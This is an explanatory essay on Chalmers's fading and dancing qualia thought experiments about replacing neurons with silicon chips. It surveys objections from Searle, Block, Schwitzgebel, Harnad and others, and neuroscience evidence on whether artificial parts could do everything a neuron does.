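Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that Joe could be conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about everything he experiences and unable to find out. In every case we know of, Chalmers says, conscious beings can generally judge their own experiences accurately when they are thinking clearly and paying attention. He presents this as a fact about the actual world, supported by a great deal of evidence, and grants that an exception would involve no contradiction. Robot's mistakes trouble him less, because if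 Robot has no experience, there is in a sense nobody there to be mistaken.

Experience fades when we fall asleep, and Chalmers thinks it would also fade if we could travel back along the evolutionary line from people to trilobites. But in both cases, abilities fade too. A drowsy person doesn't usually believe they are wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog's experience of colour is less rich than ours, and the dog is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe differs from both because he can still sort shirts by shade as well as he ever could.

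Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience probably hasn't faded. If Joe's experience is as rich as Chalmers's own, there is no reason to expect it to fade later in the series, and Robot has experience too.

The lack of a natural threshold is no objection to someone who thinks experience fades in step with the loss of living tissue, because they have no arbitrary cut-off to defend. They can say that a brain with 60 per cent of its neurons has somewhat more experience than one with 59 per cent, and so on down to zero. So Chalmers's case against them depends entirely on Joe's mistake.

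The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that Joe needn't be mistaken in this way. As Mogensen describes the proposal, Joe's experience has the same quality as the original, but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when one person is suffering than when two are. Joe would then be right that the uniforms look bright red to him. Mogensen replies that this leaves open what happens at the end. If experience keeps its quality however much the quantity falls, Robot is conscious. If it keeps its quality until the last step and then disappears, the loss is sudden after all. Bostrom could say that so little experience is left by then that losing it is not a big change. But it is hard to know what a tiny amount of a throbbing headache would be, if it isn't a mild headache.

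### Searle's patient

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle describes three ways the replacement might turn out. In the first, the chips work and the patient's mental life continues unchanged. In the second, the patient's mind remains intact while the body slowly becomes paralysed. In the third, the patient's experience shrinks while the body behaves as usual, and the patient knows it. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out, "I can't see anything. I'm going totally blind", but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object.

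Chalmers expects the outcome in which nothing changes, so he has no reason to object to it. He sets the paralysis aside as irrelevant because his principle applies only to systems that preserve the brain's functional organization, and if the patient can't move, the chips haven't preserved it. The shrinking case matters more because, if it is possible, experience could fade without anyone being wrong about it.

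Chalmers replies that nothing in this patient's brain could support the new beliefs. The patient is supposed to have gone from thinking something like "nice basketball game" to horrified amazement. A belief doesn't have to show in someone's behaviour, but Chalmers thinks it must at least show in some process inside them. The surviving neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the operation, so the amazement isn't in them. It can't be in the chips either, since Searle surely doesn't think the chips are supporting new beliefs. And it can't come from the interaction between neurons and chips, because the pattern of interaction has stayed the same.

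This is a good reply to Searle, who held that brain processes cause our thoughts. He could say that replacing tissue changes a brain's thoughts even if the pattern of activity stays the same. But then it would be a remarkable coincidence that replacing tissue produced the true belief that the patient was going blind, rather than an unrelated belief or none at all.

Chalmers's reply assumes that beliefs depend on what happens in the brain, and he grants that "a dualist of a very strong variety" would deny this. Believers in an immaterial soul often do. If the soul does the thinking, it could notice its experience shrinking and be horrified while the neurons and chips kept the person talking about basketball. For such a believer, Searle's story makes sense, and the fading qualia argument doesn't refute it.

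The interaction dilemma still applies, though. A dualist who thinks that souls move bodies should expect the wish to cry out to affect what the patient says, and so should predict Searle's paralysis, or at least some visible disturbance. Chalmers's argument would then not apply, because it assumes that the patient's behavior stays the same.

### Being wrong about one's own experience

Without Searle's patient, the argument depends on whether someone as sensible as Joe could be so wrong about his own experience. Some real people seem to be this wrong about theirs. In Anton syndrome, a person blinded by damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain denies being blind. They may describe a room they can't see and blame poor lighting when they walk into the furniture. Chalmers discusses this kind of blindness denial and accepts that the patients probably have no visual experience, though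 they believe they do.

He answers that these patients are no longer fully rational. Once the mechanisms that form their beliefs are damaged, he says, "anything goes", and people might believe that they are Napoleon or that the moon is pink. Joe, by contrast, reasons well, has no psychiatric disorder, and doesn't make up stories to cover for things he can't see. Chalmers claims only that a rational being whose mind is working properly couldn't be so mistaken.

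Mogensen thinks that Chalmers still has to explain why one version of the replacement is so much harder to accept than Anton syndrome, which actually happens. In this version, the surgeon replaces all the neurons that handle vision before touching any others. Someone who thinks that experience needs neurons might expect the patient to lose all visual experience, keep all other experience, and go on describing the game. Part of the answer is that patients with Anton syndrome reveal their blindness by bumping into things and giving wrong descriptions, while the replacement patient could catch a ball. But catching it shows only that the patient's eyes and brain are still processing information about the ball, which everyone in the debate already accepts.

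In 2023 the philosopher Ned Block, who thinks that consciousness depends on our biology, challenged the idea that nothing is wrong with Joe. According to Mogensen, Block argues that on a natural reading Joe has a pathology, because the processes that should let him know his own experiences are failing completely. An experience of pink normally leads people to judge that they are experiencing pink, but it leads Joe to insist that he is experiencing bright red.

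In his paper, Chalmers answers that Joe's processes are working as well as Chalmers's own, since the two are functionally isomorphic. Block replies that this begs the question, because it counts Joe as healthy on the basis of his functional organization alone, and the two sides disagree about whether functional organization is all that matters. Mogensen finds the objection understandable and says that Chalmers's assumptions about self-knowledge need a firmer basis. But he also thinks something is obviously bizarre about Joe, and he wouldn't be surprised if somebody found a way to repair the argument.

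One possible repair is to replace the word "pathology" with a list of conditions known to make people misjudge their experiences, such as distraction, self-deception and certain kinds of brain damage. Joe has none of them. But we compiled the list by studying people with biological brains. If having chips in place of neurons also makes people misjudge their experiences, it wouldn't be on the list, because nobody has ever been in that condition.

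A fuel gauge works in a similar way. It measures petrol using a float that rests on the surface, so if someone fills the tank with water, the gauge reads full even though it is working properly. It was reliable only because there was always petrol in the tank. According to a biological theory of consciousness, Joe's judgements about his experience might be like the gauge's readings, with living tissue in the role of petrol. Chalmers would reject the comparison because it assumes that experience can change while everything it does stays the same. But he needs an argument that this is impossible, and the implausibility of Joe was supposed to be that argument.

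People with ordinary brains also make mistakes about the edges of their experience, but this doesn't make Joe much easier to believe in. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who also discusses Chalmers's argument in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, says in a 2025 blog post that introspection, or looking inward at one's own mind, is poor at telling us whether we constantly experience things we aren't attending to. For example, you may not be able to tell whether you felt your feet in your shoes before you read this sentence. But he accepts in the same post that introspection can reliably detect an intense headache or a bright red shape in the centre of our vision, and these are almost exactly the experiences that Joe gets wrong.

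Some theories of the brain give a better reason for doubt. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks that activity within the visual areas at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience, even if it doesn't spread to the rest of the brain. Mogensen points out that such activity needn't be available for a person to report. If Lamme is right, healthy people can have experiences that they have no way of noticing, so their judgements can fail to match their experiences even without any chips. Still, overlooking an experience is a smaller error than Joe's, because he is attending to the uniforms and is wrong about how they look to him.

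### Whom could the argument persuade?

Schwitzgebel's main objection is that partial replacement is "exactly the sort of case where introspection should fail", no matter how often ordinary people are wrong about their experience. Imagine, for simplicity, that one region of the brain handles vision, and that another uses its signals to judge what the person is experiencing. A surgeon replaces only the visual region, using chips designed to send the same signals the neurons would have sent. The judging region, still made of living neurons, therefore arrives at "I'm seeing vivid red" whether or not there is any experience of red.

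Chalmers's own reply to Searle supports this conclusion. He argued that neurons receiving the same signals as before can't produce new beliefs. If Joe's experience did fade, he would be strangely mistaken about it, but the same reasoning explains why he would never notice.

The objection also makes it unclear whom Chalmers is trying to convince. The argument is unnecessary for anyone who already thinks that silicon brains can be conscious. But a doubter already believes that Robot could insist on having vivid experiences and be wrong, and so has no obvious reason to trust Joe, who has half of Robot's chips and says the same things. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, call this an audience problem and raise it against a real proposal for testing whether chips can support consciousness.

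The philosopher Susan Schneider described a chip test in a 2019 book. Surgeons temporarily suppress activity in one part of a volunteer's brain and let a silicon chip do its work. The volunteer then introspects. If the kind of experience that normally depends on that part is still there, Schneider concludes that the chip can support experience. If it isn't, we shouldn't conclude that silicon can't support experience, because the surgeons might have connected a good chip badly. The test appeals to people who worry that a machine could behave like us without being conscious, because it relies on the volunteer's introspection as well as on outward behaviour.

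Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that people with this worry shouldn't accept the result. If a chip can imitate neurons without producing experience, it can also imitate the signals the volunteer uses to work out what they are experiencing. The volunteer would then sincerely report that nothing had changed. If the chip is a perfect functional match, both sides can predict that report before the operation, so hearing it gives neither side a reason to change its mind. If the volunteer instead said that half of their visual field had gone dark, we would learn something new, but mainly that the chip hadn't copied everything the neurons did.

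Udell and Schwitzgebel still call the test promising and think it could be useful to people with suitable views about consciousness, perhaps alongside other tests. For example, someone might believe that the right organization is enough for experience but not know whether a particular chip has that organization. A volunteer's reports could help that person decide.

The audience problem is less damaging to Chalmers than to Schneider, because he asks whether anyone could be conscious and that badly mistaken, which doesn't require taking Joe's word for anything. He can also point to a difference between Joe and Robot. If Robot has no experience, nobody is having a bad headache and misjudging it, whereas Joe is conscious and misjudges all of his experience. A person who doubts that silicon can be conscious can reply that this difference doesn't matter, because the same kind of chip would cause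 both Joe's false reports and Robot's.

The argument still matters because many people believe both that consciousness needs living neurons and that a sane, attentive person couldn't be wrong about being in agony. If functional isomorphs are possible and experience fades, these people can't keep both beliefs. A patient further along the series than Joe might scream and beg for morphine while feeling almost nothing, and sincerely believe that the pain was unbearable. Those who accept this must also accept that they would be just as certain about a toothache if chips had replaced most of their neurons and the pain had nearly gone. That isn't a contradiction, and a committed defender of a biological theory may accept it. Somebody with no firm view about neurons would probably find it easier to give up the belief that consciousness needs them.

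### What follows if the argument works

Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved anything beyond doubt. He compares his thought experiments to Schrödinger's cat, which shows what people must accept to hold each interpretation of quantum mechanics, without showing which one is correct. An opponent can accept that Joe is massively mistaken, or that experience disappears at a single step. Chalmers thinks both are much less plausible than the view that nothing fades.

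If Chalmers is right, the laws of our world ensure that any functional isomorph of a conscious person is conscious too. He gives two reasons why this doesn't establish the view, held by some philosophers, that experience simply is functional organization. First, faded experience in someone like Joe is unlikely but seems to involve no contradiction, so the argument can't show that it is impossible in every sense. Second, the argument starts from the fact that he is conscious, which he knows from experience and not by logic. Even if it were contradictory for one isomorph to have experience and another to lack it, it might not be contradictory for both to lack it.

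He calls the resulting view nonreductive functionalism. It is compatible with some kinds of physicalism and with property dualism, the view that experience is a nonphysical property of physical things such as brains. A person can therefore accept the argument and still think there is more to experience than physics describes, but they can't say that replacing neurons with perfect substitutes would remove the experience.

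The conclusion covers much more than silicon. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons one by one with tiny people, each doing the work of one neuron. The people could also be normal-sized and work outside the skull, connected to it by radio. They could then gradually take over one another's tasks and keep written records, until a single clerk did everything with marks on paper. If the organization survives these changes, he thinks the whole system would be conscious, although the clerk wouldn't have its experiences. Some readers will take this as a sign that the argument contains a mistake. Chalmers answers that a hundred billion neurons do produce experience, even though that seems just as strange.

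The argument also supports only part of the principle of organizational invariance, according to which functional isomorphs have the same experiences in every detail. Joe is hard to believe in because he claims to notice bright colours and fine distinctions that his experience lacks. If his experience had changed without becoming poorer, so that red things looked to him the way blue things used to, he would still be right that the uniforms were bright and that he could tell one shade from another. The fading qualia argument gives no reason to rule out such a change.

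## Would anyone notice a switch between neurons and silicon? The dancing qualia argument

Suppose the patient with the silicon brain sees blue where they used to see red, and red where they used to see blue. They still call tomatoes red, because the chips produce the same speech as the neurons did. Philosophers call this inverted qualia, and Sydney Shoemaker and Terence Horgan defended versions of the idea in the early 1980s. If it could happen, silicon brains would be conscious, but what a brain experiences would depend partly on what it is made of. Özkural holds a similar view and expects a simulated brain's experience to have a different texture.

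The fading qualia argument can't rule out a change in the patient's experience. Halfway through the replacement, the patient might see a vivid purple where they once saw red, without being massively mistaken in the way that Joe is. Chalmers accepts this and offers another argument that doesn't depend on how experience changes along the series of brains. He needs only two brains that are physically similar but differ noticeably in experience, so that he can put both in one head and switch between them.

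### Ten steps from red to blue

Chalmers imagines that he sees red when he looks at an apple and that his silicon isomorph sees blue. He then imagines nine brains in between, in which chips have replaced 10 per cent of the neurons, 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent. This divides the change from his brain to the isomorph's into ten steps. Chalmers says that at least one of the steps from red to blue must be large enough to notice.

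Suppose one unit is the smallest colour difference a person can notice and, for illustration, that red and blue are 100 units apart. Ten steps of less than one unit each would cover less than ten units, so the colour would still be a shade of red. To cover 100 units in ten steps, at least one step has to be ten units or more. In general, if the two colours are D units apart and there are n steps, the largest step is at least D/n. A roundabout route, through green for example, would only make the steps larger.

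So two neighbouring brains differ in at most a tenth of their parts, yet their experiences differ enough that one person who had both could tell them apart. Chalmers supposes that one of these brains is his own and the other belongs to Bill. Bill has silicon chips in one small region where Chalmers has neurons, and he sees the apple as blue, or at least as a noticeably different colour from the one Chalmers sees.

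Surgeons then build a silicon circuit just like Bill's and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch. Both circuits constantly receive signals from the rest of the brain, so they stay in matching states, but the switch lets only one at a time send signals back. While the neurons are sending the signals, the backup has no effect, and Chalmers still sees red.

When someone flips the switch, the silicon circuit takes over. Chalmers's brain is now the same as Bill's, apart from some disconnected neurons that affect nothing. Since Bill sees blue, Chalmers should see blue too. If someone keeps flipping the switch, his experience of the apple should alternate between red and blue, which Chalmers calls "dancing qualia".

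But the rest of his brain receives exactly the signals it would have received if nobody had touched the switch. He doesn't start or exclaim, and his attention doesn't waver. If judgements depend on how the brain functions, he doesn't judge that anything has changed. Chalmers thinks even people who doubt this should find it hard to believe that swapping one circuit for an equivalent one could make him think "My qualia just flipped", unless he also had a disembodied mind. Chalmers finds it entirely implausible that his experience could change so much without his being able to notice, while he was paying full attention. So he concludes that the silicon circuit wouldn't change his experience.

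### How much can the switch replace?

The choice of a tenth is arbitrary. If the switch replaced a larger part of the brain, fewer steps would be needed, and the largest change in colour at a single step would have to be greater. But if it replaced half of the brain, someone could reasonably say that flipping it created a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with. Chalmers thinks the part could perhaps be as large as 20 or 25 per cent of the brain before this became a problem.

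The argument does not rule out very small inversions. Suppose that the silicon brain sees a slightly darker red, with nine shades between it and the original, and that nobody can distinguish any shade from the next. Each of the ten steps could then go unnoticed, as we would expect. Replacing 25 per cent of the brain at a time takes only four steps, so the total change could go unnoticed only if it were less than four times the smallest noticeable difference. Ordinary people may miss differences this small. In *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher Hawthorne suggests that two colour chips might produce slightly different experiences that a viewer cannot tell apart.

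Chalmers also points out that colour experience probably doesn't depend equally on every part of the brain. If it depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex, the switch could replace that whole area and make the change from red to blue at once. This would close the gap for any inversion big enough to notice. It would also avoid a problem with the ten steps. The largest change in experience might come between 60 and 70 per cent, when the person's brain would already be mostly silicon, and a doubter might not trust what such a person noticed. If the visual area is small, everything outside it can be living tissue.

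He admits three other loopholes:

- **Speed.** A circuit from an isomorph that runs much faster or slower than a human brain wouldn't work in a human head. Engineers would have to change its speed before installing it, so the argument allows that a change of speed alone might invert colours.
- **History.** Perhaps someone born in the Southern Hemisphere sees green where a physical twin born in the North sees red. No switch can change where a person was born.
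- **Attention.** Colours at the edge of our vision might change without our noticing, because we aren't attending to them.

Chalmers finds none of these loopholes attractive. Colours at the edge of vision, for example, would presumably have to change back whenever we attended to them. The loophole about history would matter to someone who thinks a brain that began as living tissue keeps something a factory-made copy never had. But the brain's past would have to affect present experience without leaving any physical trace in the brain, and it is hard to see how it could.

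### Could our experience be dancing now?

If experience depended on a brain's material as well as its organization, Chalmers thinks we would have reason to worry that our own experiences keep changing. The molecules in our neurons constantly move and change while the neurons keep doing the same work. Evolution favours brains that work reliably, but it doesn't select for physical details that make no difference to how they work. If those details affected experience, our experience of red could be changing to blue and back all day. We would normally reply that we would notice. Anyone who accepts dancing qualia can't say that, because they have already agreed that a person can miss such a change while paying attention.

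Someone who holds a biological theory of consciousness can reply that consciousness depends on the kind of material, not on the individual molecules. A river is still water even though the water in it keeps changing, and a neuron that gains and loses molecules is still living tissue. This seems a fair answer to Chalmers's claim that functional organization is the only principled place to draw a line. But anyone who gives it would have to rely on their theory to know that the apple had kept looking red for the last hour, and could no longer simply say that they would have noticed a change.

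### Failing to notice large changes

Chalmers says there would be no point in doing the experiment, because he knows he would report a constant shade of red. He thinks this result would make him even more convinced that experience depends on functional organization, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. He claims too much here, because his opponents would expect the same report, which follows from the assumption that the circuits are equivalent.

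Harnad (2012) makes this complaint in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, concluding that "you get out of a premise what you put into it". He compares feeling to heat. A computer can simulate a furnace perfectly without warming the house, and perhaps it could also reproduce what a brain does without feeling anything. We would notice the missing heat at once, but only the person who has a feeling can observe it. If swapping a part turned feeling off, nobody else could detect the change, and the person couldn't reveal it because Chalmers has assumed that their behaviour stays the same.

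That is a good objection to using the patient's report as evidence. It is weaker against the argument itself, which depends on whether the patient could fail to notice the change, not on whether they could tell a doctor. If Harnad means that they would notice but be unable to say so, they are in the position of Searle's patient, and nothing in their brain could correspond to the noticing. If feeling stopped, nobody would be there to notice. But that doesn't apply to a switch from red to blue, because the person is conscious throughout, as Mogensen points out.

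Psychologists have found that people miss large changes right in front of them. In *Change blindness*, Simons and Rensink (2005) define the term as the failure to see changes that people would normally notice easily. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, an experimenter stopped pedestrians to ask for directions. Two people carrying a door walked between them, and a different experimenter took the first one's place. About half of the pedestrians carried on giving directions without noticing.

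Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, gives an example closer to Chalmers's apple. You are looking at a picture of a street on a computer screen, and one of the cars changes from red to green. If the screen flickers at that moment, or your eyes are moving, you will probably miss the change, although you would have expected to see it. Your experience may have changed from red to green without your noticing, or it may never have included the car's colour, in which case you were wrong to think that it included everything on the screen. Frankish thinks people have false beliefs about how rich their experience is. This is an example of what Chalmers finds implausible only if your experience changed.

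The two situations are still different. Someone who misses the car's change of colour usually isn't attending to the car, and sees the difference easily once you point it out. The patient is staring at the apple and would miss the change even if warned that it was coming.

The explanation of change blindness helps Chalmers's opponents more than the fact that it happens. A sudden change on the screen normally produces a signal in the visual system that draws our attention to it, and the flicker hides that signal. So noticing a change depends on the brain receiving a signal, and flipping the switch doesn't produce one, which is why the patient would say nothing. Chalmers can accept this explanation and still find it incredible that red could turn to blue while someone is paying attention to it without anything in the brain registering the change.

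### Comparing the apple with a memory

To notice that an apple has changed colour, the patient has to compare how it looks now with how it looked a moment ago. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that Chalmers overlooks this. They agree that it would be very implausible for a person to experience the colours dancing and report nothing. But they say he confuses a change of experience with an experience of change, when one experience can replace another without the person experiencing the replacement.

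They call the person CarboBob when the living visual cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon one is. CarboBob sees an apple as red, and SiliBob sees the same apple as blue. After the switch, SiliBob remembers looking at the apple a second ago. If remembering a colour means reconstructing it with the visual cortex, he now does this with the silicon one, so he remembers the apple as blue too and, as far as he can tell, it has always been blue.

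They also imagine a switch that instantly replaces the whole brain, destroying the old one each time. The new silicon brain would be in the same state even if there had never been a living one, so its owner has no more reason to notice a change than someone who had always had a silicon brain. They think the same is true when only the cortex is replaced. Chalmers can reject this comparison, since he restricts the switch to a small part of the brain because replacing a larger part might create a new person. But their point about memory doesn't depend on whether the switch creates a new person.

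Research on illusions gives their distinction some support. In one, a ring of dots keeps changing colour, but the dots seem to stop changing when the ring starts to rotate. Watzl uses such illusions to argue that the changes we experience are not closely related to the changes in our experience itself. However, the illusion requires movement, and the apple does not move.

The memory objection makes SiliBob's mistake less strange than Joe's. SiliBob is right that he is having a vivid colour experience now, and is wrong only about whether it matches the one he had a second ago. That is still a large mistake, but we could explain it without supposing that he is out of touch with everything he is feeling.

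However, the objection fails if the patient can compare two colours at the same time. Hawthorne describes twins, Fred and Twin Fred, who are told that the right side of their visual field will change several times in five minutes, but not when. Fred's stays red. Twin Fred's switches between red and blue, but whenever he compares the two sides, he says what Fred says. At one point he judges that the sides match when the left is red and the right is blue. Hawthorne uses the case to criticise a theory about how we refer to our experiences, and he says it is far from clear that the case is possible.

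A surgeon could put Chalmers's patient in much the same position by installing the switch only in the left visual cortex, which handles the right half of the visual field. If the material of that area determines how colours look, a patient facing a plain red wall would see the right half as blue and insist that the wall was the same colour all over, even though they could compare the two halves without relying on memory. An opponent could answer, in line with Schwitzgebel's point about introspection, that the part of the brain that makes the comparison receives the same signals as before. But they would have to accept that someone can be badly wrong about two colours they are experiencing together.

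Aides objects instead that the patient might notice the switching. If the brain works partly at random, the living circuit and its silicon copy might quickly end up in different states, even if the copy is a good one. Switching between them could produce a pattern that neither would produce alone. He compares this to making two slightly different videos with the same program and alternating between their frames. Each video looks normal, but the combined one might flicker.

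In a real experiment, the two circuits might well drift apart, so that switching between them caused a flicker. But the same could happen with two living circuits. The patient would be noticing a mismatch between the circuits' signals, which isn't evidence about whether silicon feels different from neurons. The surgeon could also match the circuits' states just before each switch, leaving little or no mismatch to notice.

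### Switching consciousness off and on

Chalmers applies the same argument to the idea that silicon brains have no experience. If a patient's headache goes from full strength to nothing in ten steps, at least one step must remove a tenth of it or more. Flipping a switch back and forth at that step would make the headache ease and return several times a minute, but the patient would never feel relieved or mention it. In 1995 he thought this argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument, because it is harder to believe that someone could miss a sudden, striking change.

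Mogensen reports that Chalmers had changed his mind by 2010 and now considers the fading qualia argument stronger, but does not give Chalmers's reason. The memory objection would be a good reason. It can explain why someone doesn't notice that red has become blue, but not why Joe, who sees pale pink, says he is seeing bright red right now.

The same is true of a switch that dims experience. Suppose the patient's memories dim too, so they can't tell that the apple used to look brighter. They still say it looks bright now, and they are wrong. Joe makes the same mistake, and anyone who can accept it in Joe can probably accept it here. So the switch adds little independent support to the case against people who think the patient gradually loses consciousness, though it makes the consequence of their view more vivid. It adds more to the case against people who think the patient stays conscious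 but no longer feels things as a human does, because the fading argument doesn't apply to them.

The switch also makes the loss reversible. If "soul" means consciousness, and it fades as chips replace neurons, then at some stage a surgeon could remove and restore at least a tenth of it by flipping the switch, while the patient went on describing the apple.

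## Could an artificial part do everything a neuron does?

When the surgeon flips the switch, the patient's behaviour stays the same only if the silicon circuit does everything the living one did. The fading qualia argument depends on the same assumption, because Joe can go on sorting shirts by shade only if his chips do everything the neurons they replaced did. This assumption, which we can call the equivalence premise, is that for any neuron, there could be an artificial part with the same effects on the rest of the brain.

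Chalmers gives little support for the claim that an artificial part could do everything a neuron does. He points out that people already have prosthetic arms and legs, expects prosthetic eyes in the foreseeable future, and sees no reason why a prosthetic neuron should be impossible in principle. But a prosthetic arm copies only some of what an arm does. It grips and lifts but doesn't heal or sweat, which hardly matters for picking up a cup. Nobody knows everything a neuron does, or which of its functions matter to experience.

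### What neurons do besides firing

In the simplest textbook picture, a neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires an electrical pulse, called a spike, if the total is high enough. The spike travels along a fibre and releases chemicals at synapses, the junctions with other cells. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao argues that this picture leaves out much of what neuroscientists have learned in the past forty years.

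Neurons receive most of their signals on branching fibres called dendrites, which can produce small spikes of their own. These spikes release chemicals nearby but rarely affect the rest of the cell, so Cao suggests that the working unit may sometimes be a dendrite rather than a whole neuron.

Chemicals also spread beyond the synapses. Nitric oxide, a gas that some neurons make, passes straight through cell membranes and affects whatever is nearby. Block gives other examples in a passage quoted in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023). Neurotransmitters seep slowly into the fluid around cells, and many kinds of molecules pass between neurons through channels called gap junctions.

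Nitric oxide complicates the step in Chalmers's series where a digital link replaces the chemistry between two neighbouring chips. If the original neurons released this gas, a third neuron nearby would now receive less of it, even though no fibre ever connected it to them. The chips would have to keep making the gas, or calculate its effect on the third neuron and produce that effect another way.

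There is also good evidence that glial cells contribute to the processing, in which case Chalmers's chips must replace them too. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, help regulate synapses, and Cao cites a 2016 experiment in which they directly controlled startle responses in fruit flies. Neurons also can't survive without glia, so a chip that replaced an astrocyte would have to keep the remaining neurons alive as well as exchange signals with them.

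Neurons also affect one another through electric fields. In 2011, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues found that very weak fields could shift the timing of spikes in slices of rat brain. Godfrey-Smith suspects that large-scale electrical rhythms are important to experience. He describes a 2020 experiment by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues, who showed fruit flies a large and a small object flickering at different rates. The flies usually preferred the large one. When the experimenters activated a reward circuit to make the small one more attractive, a rhythm in the flies' brains switched from matching the large object's flicker to matching the small one's. This connects the rhythm with attention but doesn't show that it produces experience. Still, a chip that sent the right signals along the right wires but generated no field would contribute nothing to such a rhythm.

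Neurons also change as they work. They strengthen and weaken synapses, grow new connections, and adjust their own sensitivity to keep their activity within limits. A chip that matched a neuron perfectly on the day of the operation would be a poor match a year later unless it had changed as the neuron would have.

Even a neuron's energy supply is hard to separate from its signalling. Cells store energy in a molecule called ATP, but neurons and astrocytes also release ATP as a signal. Adenosine, which forms when ATP breaks down, also acts on neurons, and coffee keeps people awake by blocking its effects. Cao concludes that the brain's metabolism and information processing are inseparable.

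None of this proves that an artificial part couldn't do everything a neuron does. Engineers could add chemical sensors, tiny reservoirs and a source of electric current to a chip, though each addition would make the chip more like a cell.

### How fine does the copy have to be?

Chalmers only requires a chip to copy enough about a neuron to determine how the person is disposed to behave. Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, objects that we can also describe behaviour in more or less detail. If the patient lifts an arm a millisecond later or a millimetre higher than they would have, the behaviour is the same for most purposes, but the movement is slightly different. Godfrey-Smith thinks it makes no sense to ask how accurate the timing must be in a "perfect" duplicate, because two systems can only be functionally similar to some degree.

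The problem of grain is that the more finely we describe a function, the fewer materials can perform it. An abacus and a pocket calculator can both add 17 and 25. If the function includes giving the answer within a hundredth of a second, the abacus no longer qualifies. If it also includes giving off the same amount of heat as the calculator at each step, almost nothing but another calculator of the same design qualifies.

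Philosophers call the opposite idea multiple realizability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* entry defines as the thesis that many different physical kinds can realize a single mental kind, such as pain. Cao doubts that this is true of human minds, and her argument doesn't require carbon to have any special power. She points out that there is probably no set of green materials that could do everything a brain does. A green brain would then be impossible, even though being greyish-pink isn't one of the brain's functions.

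The equivalence premise therefore holds only if there is a level of description fine enough to capture whatever experience depends on, but coarse enough for silicon to match. Nobody knows whether such a level exists. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who works on brain mapping, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists don't agree on what would count as "good enough" even for a computer model of a brain.

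Godfrey-Smith argues that small errors would add up during the replacement. Suppose each chip responds a tenth of a millisecond late. A signal that passes through 20 of them will arrive two milliseconds late. In a 1998 experiment on cultured rat neurons, Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo found that a synapse grew stronger if the sending cell fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weaker if it fired up to about 20 milliseconds after. When two cells fire almost together, a delay of two milliseconds can reverse their order, so the brain will sometimes weaken a connection that it would have strengthened. Godfrey-Smith expects experience to change as such differences build up, at first a little and then a lot.

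Chalmers has replied that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing." Neurons are noisy, so a brain's response always falls within a range, and a chip does as well as the neuron if its response falls within the same range. Godfrey-Smith answers that Chalmers considers only a single response. Neurons are always changing because of what they have just done, so the effects compound over time.

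The same is true of a living brain without any chips. If we could run the same morning twice in the same brain, noise would make the two runs differ, and learning would widen the gap. Nobody would conclude that the person had stopped having experiences in one of them. Godfrey-Smith's objection succeeds only if the chips push the patient's history outside the range of histories the living brain could have had. They may well do so, but accumulating errors alone don't show it.

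Joe is just as hard to believe in if his timing is slightly off. If he speaks 30 milliseconds late and his handwriting is a little shaky, but he still judges that the uniforms are bright red when they look pale pink to him, he is as mistaken as before. The fading qualia argument requires a sane person whose judgements stay the same while their experience fades, but that person need not be an exact isomorph. Godfrey-Smith has a good answer only if the chips would disturb the patient's thinking as well as their timing. He believes they would, because he expects the patient's brain to work more and more differently as the operation continues.

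### What engineers have built

Existing devices copy some of what neurons do, a few of them very well. In *Optimal Solid State Neurons* (2019), Kamal Abu-Hassan, Alain Nogaret and colleagues modelled two kinds of rat neuron, one from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and one that helps to control breathing. They used recordings from living cells to set the properties of each artificial ion channel in an analogue circuit. When they fed the same currents into the circuits and the cells, the responses were nearly identical, and the circuits used about 140 nanowatts of power. But this tested only one kind of input. A neuron in the brain receives signals at thousands of synapses spread over its dendrites, and these circuits had no dendrites and released no chemicals.

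A more recent device fires pulses of about a tenth of a volt, similar to those of a living cell, while earlier artificial neurons needed roughly ten times as much. Shuai Fu, Jun Yao and colleagues described it in *Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values* (2025). It contains protein nanowires, which are extremely thin conducting filaments obtained from bacteria. The team connected it to chemical sensors, so that nearby substances changed how it fired, and to living cells, whose signals it processed in real time. It therefore does part of what Chalmers's transducers would do. To replace a neuron, it would also have to send chemical signals back, form and adjust thousands of connections, and fit into a space a few hundredths of a millimetre across.

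Even a single neuron is difficult to simulate. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to predict when a large neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would fire. They needed networks of five to eight layers. A single hidden layer was enough when they removed one type of receptor that makes dendrites respond in more complicated ways, so the dendrites accounted for much of the difficulty. But the neuron they were copying was itself a detailed computer model that left out most of the chemistry, glia and growth. Cao adds that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes enormous computation. A simulation that included all the molecules might be impossible to run in the time and space a brain has.

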